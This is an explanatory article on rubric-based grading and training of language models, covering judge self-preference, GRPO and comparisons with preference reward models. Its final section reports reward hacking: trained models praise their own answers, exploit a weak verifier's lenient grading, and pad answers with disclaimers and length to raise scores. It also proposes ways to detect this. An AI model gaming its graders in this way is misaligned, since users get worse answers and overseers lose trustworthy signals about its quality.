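Scores for single answers are less reliable. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with machine-written rubrics, the rubric-based verifier's scores for individual cases correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a language-model judge without the rubric. The reported significance levels imply a sample of only about 50 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even a correlation of 0.54 leaves a lot of error in individual scores, which matters when developers use them as training rewards.

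### Judges that prefer their own answers

Arena reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* in September 2026 that language models prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answer in 40% of its comparisons, the model itself would choose it in 68%.

Such a preference isn't necessarily a bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ask whether strong models favour their own answers because those answers are better. Comparing a model's choices with those of human judges helps, since people should also prefer the better answer. But if people miss an error in the other answer and the model rightly prefers its own because of that error, the comparison counts the model's choice as self-preference.

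A yes-or-no question about one criterion should leave less room for favouritism than a choice between two whole answers. A judge may score answers in its own style higher, but style doesn't affect whether an answer mentions bleeding. ProfBench provides some evidence. Wang and colleagues compared each judge's marks with those of human experts on answers from three models that also served as judges. The table shows the percentage of criteria the judge marked as met minus the percentage the humans marked as met.

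| Judge | o3's answers | Grok 4's answers | DeepSeek R1's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, at high reasoning effort | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | −8.8 | −9.3 |

The o3 judge favored its own answers by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Grok 4 graded DeepSeek's answers most leniently, while DeepSeek R1 graded all answers strictly, including its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge on XpertBench, gave its own answers the lowest score of the 14 models.

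Grading by criteria therefore probably reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. These results aren't in the same units as Arena's 70%. A direct test would have the same judge score a set of answers with a rubric and also choose between them without one. Even a 1.5-point advantage slightly exceeds the gap between first and second place on XpertBench.

Self-preference can also arise when a model writes the criteria. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, for having Gemini 2.5 Pro generate both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored more than 97% on every part of it. This can happen even with an unbiased judge, because a model's answers are likely to cover the same points as the criteria it writes. XpertBench's machine drafts carry less of this risk because experts revise them.

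### What the list shows and what it misses

Unlike a vote, which records only the winner, a rubric also records what each answer got wrong. For example, if a rubric gives five points for a warning about bleeding, two answers that omit it both lose those points.

The criteria can also be grouped by subject. On PRBench's criteria about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. On XpertBench, GPT-5.4 scored 85% in finance and 43% in engineering and applied science. A developer can act on such results more easily than on a lost vote, and a bank choosing a model can compare finance scores, which an overall ranking doesn't show.

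Longer answers have some advantage under a rubric too, because they have more chances to meet a criterion, but on ProfBench the advantage was small. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more briefly, its answers became 31% shorter and its score fell by 3 points. Making the answers 32% longer added 1 point.

The most serious weakness is that nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the warfarin user to avoid ibuprofen but recommends 50 grams of paracetamol, about a hundred times a normal dose. No criterion in the imaginary rubric mentions paracetamol, so the score stays the same.

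*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in medical answers. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. A language model that had not seen the rubric inserted one error into an answer and left the rest unchanged. The verifier then scored the original and altered versions separately. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the two scores were often the same.

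Many of the planted errors were serious, but some may not have deserved a penalty. In about 80% of reviews of a sample, clinicians judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but two reviewers of the same pair agreed only 69% of the time.

Another experiment by Farrow and colleagues shows that rubrics work best when they name specific facts. They scored 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers with different kinds of rubric. The results depended heavily on the verifier's own knowledge with general rubrics, and less so with detailed ones. When they removed the fact-checking criteria from the detailed rubrics, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. The share of those pairs in which the correct answer scored higher fell from about 77% to about 47%, as calculated from their figures.

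Adding criteria for the planted types of error helped the verifier find those errors, but only because the researchers knew what to look for. Checking the answer's claims against outside sources also caught some errors that the rubrics had missed, without needing a list of likely mistakes. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, so a clinician would still need to check a low score from either.

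## Does training on rubric scores beat training on preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a developer can use a rubric score as the reward instead of the score from a reward model trained on preference comparisons. In most experiments so far, this has made models better at meeting explicit requirements. Few of those experiments included a strong reward model as a baseline. In one that did, training with the reward model gave better results on general requests.

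### The training loop

Much of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16.
2. The verifier grades each answer against the prompt's rubric.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
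4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers about warfarin and ibuprofen, and they score 70%, 50%, 50% and 30%. The average is 50%, so the algorithm makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely, while the middle two have no effect. If all four scored 70%, the model would learn nothing from them, even if a pharmacist thought one was much better than the rest. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point.

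A verifiable reward is a special case of this method, with a single criterion that a program can check. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Constitutional AI among the method's forerunners. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's 2022 technique for improving a model with a set of written principles instead of direct human feedback.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) argue that adding up the points loses information, because answers that meet different criteria can receive the same reward. The weights are also fixed, so they don't reflect how well each criterion separates the answers in the current group. Yazdani and colleagues instead estimate quality from the whole pattern of criteria met, using the kind of statistical model that examiners use for test questions. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher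 on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Rubrics against a judge's overall mark

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. They work at Scale AI, which created PRBench.

GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for medicine and o3-mini wrote those for science. Each model was given the question and a reference answer, and produced 7.5 criteria per question on average, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150, to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric lists the lower dose as an essential criterion.

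Gunjal and colleagues turned the rubrics into rewards in two ways. In explicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini checks the answer against each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria it meets (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall). In implicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall, so the best version still relied on an overall judgement guided by the rubric.

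In the main baseline, the same judge marked answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation raised scores over this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, in relative terms. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Implicit aggregation had only a small gain over a baseline in which the judge could see the reference answer.

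A further experiment helps to show where the gain came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Their benefits therefore overlap, but a rubric still helped when a reference answer was available. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest tailored rubrics significantly beat the reference-guided mark, but the gap is only 0.3 points. Two of their runs with nearly identical descriptions scored 35.9% and 37.2%, so differences of about a point mean little.

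By that standard, the physicians' own rubrics, at 34.8%, did about as well as machine-written ones based on reference answers. The importance labels also made little difference, although such weights matter a lot in grading a single answer. Removing them moved the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics help small judges most. The table shows the scores of models trained with four different judges.

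| Judge during training | Overall mark | With rubric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The smallest judge gained most, but the next smallest gained almost nothing, so the pattern of smaller judges gaining more depends on a single judge. A separate test without training supports that pattern better. Judges of several sizes scored about 3,000 pairs, each with a clinician-approved answer and a version of it that o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped judges of every size score the approved answer higher, and the smaller judges improved most.

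Gunjal and colleagues had no baseline that used a reward model trained on preferences. Their results show that a rubric can improve on a judge's overall mark, but not whether it can improve on preferences.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two signals directly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, and used 130,000 requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

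To create each checklist, four models of different sizes first answered the request, which gave answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail as yes-or-no questions, each weighted from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. Training on these checklists gave a score of 75.3% on FollowBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 72.8% for checklists written from the request alone.

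The same large model graded each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the marks. Language models are poor at exact checks, such as whether a text contains a letter three times, so for those items the model also wrote a small program to do the check. The researchers then averaged the program's result with the model's mark.

Qwen wrote two answers to each request, and the one with the higher checklist score counted as preferred. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, rather than with GRPO. The checklist replaced human votes, but the rest was ordinary preference training.

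Two baselines instead used reward models to choose between answers, Skywork (27 billion parameters) in one and ArmoRM (8 billion) in the other. Another baseline used the 72-billion-parameter model to choose without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
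| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

All figures are percentages, and the IFEval row averages four versions of the score. The first three benchmarks test whether an answer meets stated requirements, such as a format or a word limit. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model judges which of two answers to a general request is better overall, and the scores shown correct for style or length.

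Checklists did best on all three tests of following stated requirements, and Skywork did best on both general tests. Training with Skywork raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.3 points, compared with 0.9 for checklists. Each training signal worked best on the tests that most resembled it. Only checklists improved all five scores, so the paper's title is fair if "better" means more consistent, but it doesn't hold for every kind of task.

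Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists make the model attend to the whole request. Some FollowBench questions add a condition on content, such as requiring an answer about how economic data might affect interest rates to also consider inflation. On these questions, checklist training raised the share of answers that met every requirement from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%.

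The reward models were nevertheless better at predicting the preferred answer. On the difficult chat pairs in RewardBench, a test for reward models, Skywork chose correctly 89.9% of the time and the checklist 80.7%. On safety, the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%. Accuracy at predicting preferences is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a signal will train a model.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the checklist's grader was nearly three times the size of Skywork. Grading also took about four days on eight high-end graphics chips, while training took about three hours. The benefit depended on the starting model too. When Viswanathan and colleagues began with the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B, checklist training lowered its Arena-Hard score from 24.1% to 21.6%, and on FollowBench it did worse than training the model to imitate answers from WildChat.

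### Rubric rewards at Ant Group, Meta and Moonshot AI

Some companies that develop large models have also described training with rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University on creative and emotional writing, where few answers are simply right or wrong. The team collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples.

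Huang and colleagues' rubrics score answers on a scale instead of giving a yes or no. One, for a plain narrative style, rewards short sentences, concrete detail and restrained emotion, and penalizes writing that sounds preachy or artificial. Failing a critical criterion can cancel the whole reward. They found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought little benefit. Training on strict instructions and creative writing at the same time often lowered overall performance, so they trained on instructions first.

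The model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 20 times its size. The largest gain, 13 points, was on a test of judging creative writing, and the average gain on the other six was 3.9 points. The model's IFEval score fell by 1.9 points. Huang and colleagues' results include no version of the model trained with a preference reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later compared the released model with one of its own. The two models differed in data and training settings as well as rewards, but the paper concluded that reliable gains depend on how developers build rubrics and combine them with other signals.

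At Meta, He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, a tuned version of which had caused the dispute over Arena's ranking. Annotators from Surge, which criticised Arena, wrote 1,645 test prompts and a rubric for each, keeping only prompts on which a model had failed. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate in the first results, at 77.9%.

He and colleagues adapted one copy of Maverick to write rubrics for new prompts, using thousands of human examples, and another to act as the verifier. The adapted verifier matched human verdicts better than the original model, with an F1 score of 0.73 instead of 0.52. Training with this verifier raised Maverick's pass rate from 51.4% to 58.1%, and its score on a separate test of long conversations from 37.4% to 40.3%. The researchers did not compare these results with a preference-trained model either.

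Maverick earned a reward only for meeting the entire rubric. When He and colleagues gave partial credit for each criterion, the pass rate was 53.6%. The test gives no partial credit, so it favours the stricter reward. With partial credit, Maverick did better on multi-turn conversations but fell below its starting score on complex single requests. For an equal mixture of the two rewards, He and colleagues report an average of 55.7%, but the three category scores they list average 52.8%.

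*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also counts Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, among the models trained with rubric rewards. The paper describes Kimi K2 as critiquing answers itself and weighing the written criteria against its own judgments of quality.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case that rubrics can restore room for improvement through training. They argue that a reward most needs to be accurate about the best answers, because training makes a model write more of the answers that the reward ranks highest.

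Their theory starts from a standard result about training that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model move further from the original. If the rewards of the original model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards makes up 63% of what the trained model writes, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%.

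The trained model's chance of beating its original version is

W = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The function q(u) gives the true rank of the answers to which the reward gives rank u, so a perfect reward has q(u) = u. The table applies the formula to a reward that is correct except that it reverses the order within either the worst or the best fifth of answers.

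| β | Perfect reward | Worst fifth reversed | Best fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (light training) | 65.7% | 65.5% | 65.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| 0.02 (hard training) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 82.0% |

Reward errors on bad answers hardly matter, because the trained model almost never writes them. When the errors are on the best answers, the win rate rises and then falls, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly soon brings the win rate close to the ideal.

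The argument applies to any reward, so it doesn't by itself favour rubrics. It also assumes that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality. A reward model that scores a long answer above an equally good short one breaks that assumption, and much of the criticism of reward models concerns such errors.

The case for rubrics is that they should depend less on which model wrote the training answers. A weak model rarely writes excellent answers, so a reward model trained on comparisons of its answers learns little about excellent ones. A developer can add answers from a stronger model, but the reward model may then learn to recognise that model's style. A rubric should be less sensitive to style because it only checks what its criteria mention. But several good answers may meet the same criteria and tie, and a model trained with GRPO then learns nothing from the differences between them.

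To break such ties, Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 write a rubric and then revise it in rounds. In each round, they score a pool of answers with the current rubric and show GPT-4.1 the top two, and it adds or rewrites criteria to separate them. One question describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also gave points for mentioning urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and other nerves that the clot might affect. Only one answer mentioned these, and it won by 25 points to 22.

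They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, the raw version of a small model. They used GPT-4.1 to compare the results with Qwen3-8B, the finished version, which reasons before answering. In medicine, they also trained ordinary reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, trained on the raw model's answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
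| Reward model, trained on those and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric refined with four pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The initial rubric did worse than both reward models on win rate and about the same on HealthBench. The advantage appeared only after refinement. The best rubric beat the best reward model by 3.7 points on win rate, which is close to the margin of error for 1,000 test prompts. Its lead of about 5 points on HealthBench is better evidence because physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria.

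Refining the rubrics also delayed overoptimisation. In longer runs on medical and financial questions, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, improved early and then declined quickly. With rubrics refined on several diverse pairs, the win rate and the score on expert-written criteria, both measured separately from the training reward, stayed high until late in training. These runs compared rubrics only with one another, so they don't show how soon the reward models would have failed.

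Even after refinement, the rubrics were weak at comparing strong answers. On pairs of answers from the finished Qwen3-8B, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40% of the time and the refined ones 48–49%, with ties counted as errors. On pairs from the raw model, agreement was about 66% for the initial rubrics and 69–70% for the refined ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't include reward models in this test, so their claim that rubrics judge the best answers more accurately has only indirect support from the training results.

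### Learning from stronger models

In most of these experiments, a stronger model wrote the rubrics or graded the answers, so the gain could come from distillation, in which a small model acquires a larger one's knowledge. For example, GPT-4.1 found the imaging criterion by reading a strong model's answer, and the reward then encouraged the small model to meet it.

Some of the evidence suggests that more than copying is involved:

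- When Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers, its Arena-Hard score fell from 42.8% to 29.2%. The same large model also did worse as a judge without the checklist than with it.
- In *Rubrics as Rewards*, even rubrics that Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o's rubrics and 23.9% for the judge's overall mark. The writer was about the same size as the model in training, although the stronger GPT-4o-mini did the grading.
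- *RubricEM* (2026) first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing research reports. Rubric training then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 49.2 to 55.5, which was higher than its teacher's.

A small model can outperform its teacher on one kind of task and still depend on a stronger grader. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to write the criteria, in which case the knowledge has to come from somewhere else. Gunjal and colleagues found, encouragingly, that physicians' rubrics worked about as well as machine-written ones, but they used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* draws its rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and gives the judge background material that the model in training never sees. The model it trained was also small,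 with 8 billion parameters.

### Whether the tests and baselines were fair

Many of the reported gains come from tests that resemble the training reward. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward the model and to grade its HealthBench answers. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to choose the winners. They did this so that disagreement between two judges wouldn't obscure the effect of better rubrics, but a model could score well by giving the kinds of answers GPT-4.1 tends to rate highly. Training with one verifier and testing with another, as He and colleagues did, avoids part of the problem.

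Gains are smaller on tests that don't rely on a language model's judgment. The relative improvement was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, compared with 31% on HealthBench. Three of the papers used IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow the instructions. The score rose by 1.3 points for Viswanathan and colleagues and by 0.1 for He and colleagues, but fell by 1.9 for Huang and colleagues. Maverick already scored 89.9%, so it had little room to improve.

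Rubric training doesn't always favour longer answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on some of Meta's prompts, spending about $12 on grading. Answers to the 81 test prompts became 33% shorter on average, while the number with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30. With so few prompts, that increase could be due to chance. The rubric score on the training prompts began to fall after the third of five passes through the data.

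The preference baselines were often weak or missing. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models on GPT-4.1's choices for about 5,000 prompts, far fewer than large developers can collect. They acknowledge that others have trained successful reward models on up to 20 million examples, but argue that rubrics are most useful where data on that scale doesn't exist, as in medicine.

A rubric-based judge can predict which answer is preferred about as well as a reward model trained on a very large preference dataset. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that its judge, built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 84.9 on tests of this kind. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, from a newer series than the one Viswanathan and colleagues used, scored 84.3. These scores are weak evidence of which would train a better model, because the older Skywork model predicted preferences more accurately than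 checklists and still made Qwen worse at following instructions.

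## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a rubric?

A model trained on rubric scores can learn to raise its score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Ant Group's experiments. The model began to praise its own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice it was about to give was the most relevant, and the verifier often accepted such claims.

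*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of reward hacking. The verifier can give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, which a better verifier fixes. The rubric can also leave out something important, and this remains a problem even when the verifier marks every criterion correctly.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. For each subject, they trained one copy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria but were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers,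 the weak verifier matched the majority verdict of these reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier matched it on 92% in both subjects.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

To track verifier errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test prompts in each subject every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

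exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the judges all reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

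By the end of training with the weak verifier, the reference judges considered most of the new credit undeserved. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the undeserved share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The reference judges gave larger models higher scores, but those models exploited the weak verifier just as much.

The strong verifier's rate is roughly what its ordinary mistakes would produce. On the untrained model's medical answers, it wrongly credited 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly denied credit for 3.2%. If the answers actually met about 29% of the criteria, as the judges' marks suggest, the verifier credited about 31%, and 4.8/31 ≈ 15% of that credit was wrong. The same calculation for the weak verifier gives just under a third, because even a fairly accurate grader gives a lot of wrong credit when most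 criteria are unmet. The weak verifier's rate climbed from there to 65%, which suggests that the model was learning where that verifier fails. The strong verifier's results show no such learning.

It is also unclear which is right when the strong verifier and the reference judges disagree. On a separate set of medical answers marked by human experts, the judges had a macro F1 of 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the strong verifier and 0.76 for the weak one. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the judges' errors.

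A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself mean that answers are getting worse, because credit given by mistake makes up a larger share of new credit once real improvements run out. HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, provides a separate check. With the weak verifier, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, still well above where it started. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this drop as losing a quarter of the gain, though their figures work out to about a fifth. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

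### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The warfarin examples here are invented.

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). A criterion asks for a warning about serious bleeding and a list of its signs. The answer gives only the warning, and the verifier marks the whole criterion as met.
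- Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it (34.6%). A criterion asks the answer to explain why the user should call a pharmacist. The answer recommends the call without a reason, and the verifier supplies the reason itself.
- Matching too loosely (29.4%). A criterion asks for the fact that ibuprofen makes platelets less able to stop bleeding. The answer says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, and the verifier accepts it because both are side effects of ibuprofen.

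The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. So the model received more undeserved credit of the same kinds, with no new kind emerging late in training.

Some of these mistakes come from the rubric itself. A developer could split a compound criterion in two so that the verifier doesn't misjudge answers that meet only one part. Implied content is harder to handle because physicians also disagree about whether an implied warning is enough.

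### Knowing when to stop

With the weak verifier, the training reward was still at or near its highest value at the end of training, so a developer who watches only that reward will train for too long. Three reference judges would reveal the problem, but they are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge.

They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

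Δ = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)]

The average is per token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's answers without the rubric become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

In the four main runs, this gap tracked the reference judges' score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, the gap levelled off or reversed midway through training, while the training reward kept rising. The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures only how far the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria.

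### When the list is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubrics themselves by comparing the medical model trained with the strong verifier to its untrained version on 500 prompts. The three reference judges chose between the two models' answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it (a rubric-free judgement).

With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The verifier can't be the cause of this reversal, because the same three models judged both times.

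In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They covered more, but they were also unfocused and repetitive and contained more false statements. A stronger verifier reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

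The instructions to the judges probably made the result more extreme. The judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On the correctness scale, an answer with one or two errors gets 5 and an answer with five or more gets 1, however many correct claims it contains. An answer that triples in length at the same error rate therefore loses points, which may explain most of the result. As training progressed, answers that met more of the criteria for including something also tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The fall in the correctness rating therefore doesn't show that the model knew less medicine, but the number of false claims still matters to patients as well as the proportion, since a wrong dose can do harm even when the rest of the answer is correct.

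No people took part in the comparison. Voters on Arena tend to favour longer answers, so they might have liked the trained model's answers more than these judges did.

### Criteria that reward including something

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this happens because rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require the answer to be free of errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither class.

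| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

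The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any medical answer without knowing any medicine. Scores on presence-based criteria as a whole rose by 14.9 points. Weighted by their share of the rubric, that accounts for 13.4 of the 13.5 points gained in the rubric score.

The imbalance is hard to avoid, because the facts an answer needs are easier to list than the mistakes it might contain. A model without access to the list scores best by mentioning many facts, because a correct guess earns points and a wrong one usually loses none.

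This explanation fits the results, but Mahmoud and colleagues present it as a correlation. They left the direct test, training a second model on rubrics that put more weight on errors, for future work. They ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They tested for gaps in the rubric only with the 7-billion-parameter model. The runs with 14 and 32 billion parameters covered only verifier errors in medicine.

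In a second comparison, on HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and its conciseness rating by 1.38 instead of 2.91. The difference must come from the prompts and the answers to them, because the model had trained on the same RubricHub criteria as before and the judges rated the answers without seeing HealthBench's criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effect with HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight is absence-based, but that can't explain the smaller fall in these rubric-free ratings.

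On HealthBench, the model trained with the strong verifier improved by about ten points on the physicians' criteria but got slightly worse on the judges' overall rating. Whether this training still had room to improve the model therefore depends on which of these independent standards one trusts.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. For example, if many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, a model can meet that criterion by opening every answer with a tidy list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, usually 30% or 50%, while keeping at least three. The same reduced list applies to all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The method requires no extra calls to the verifier.

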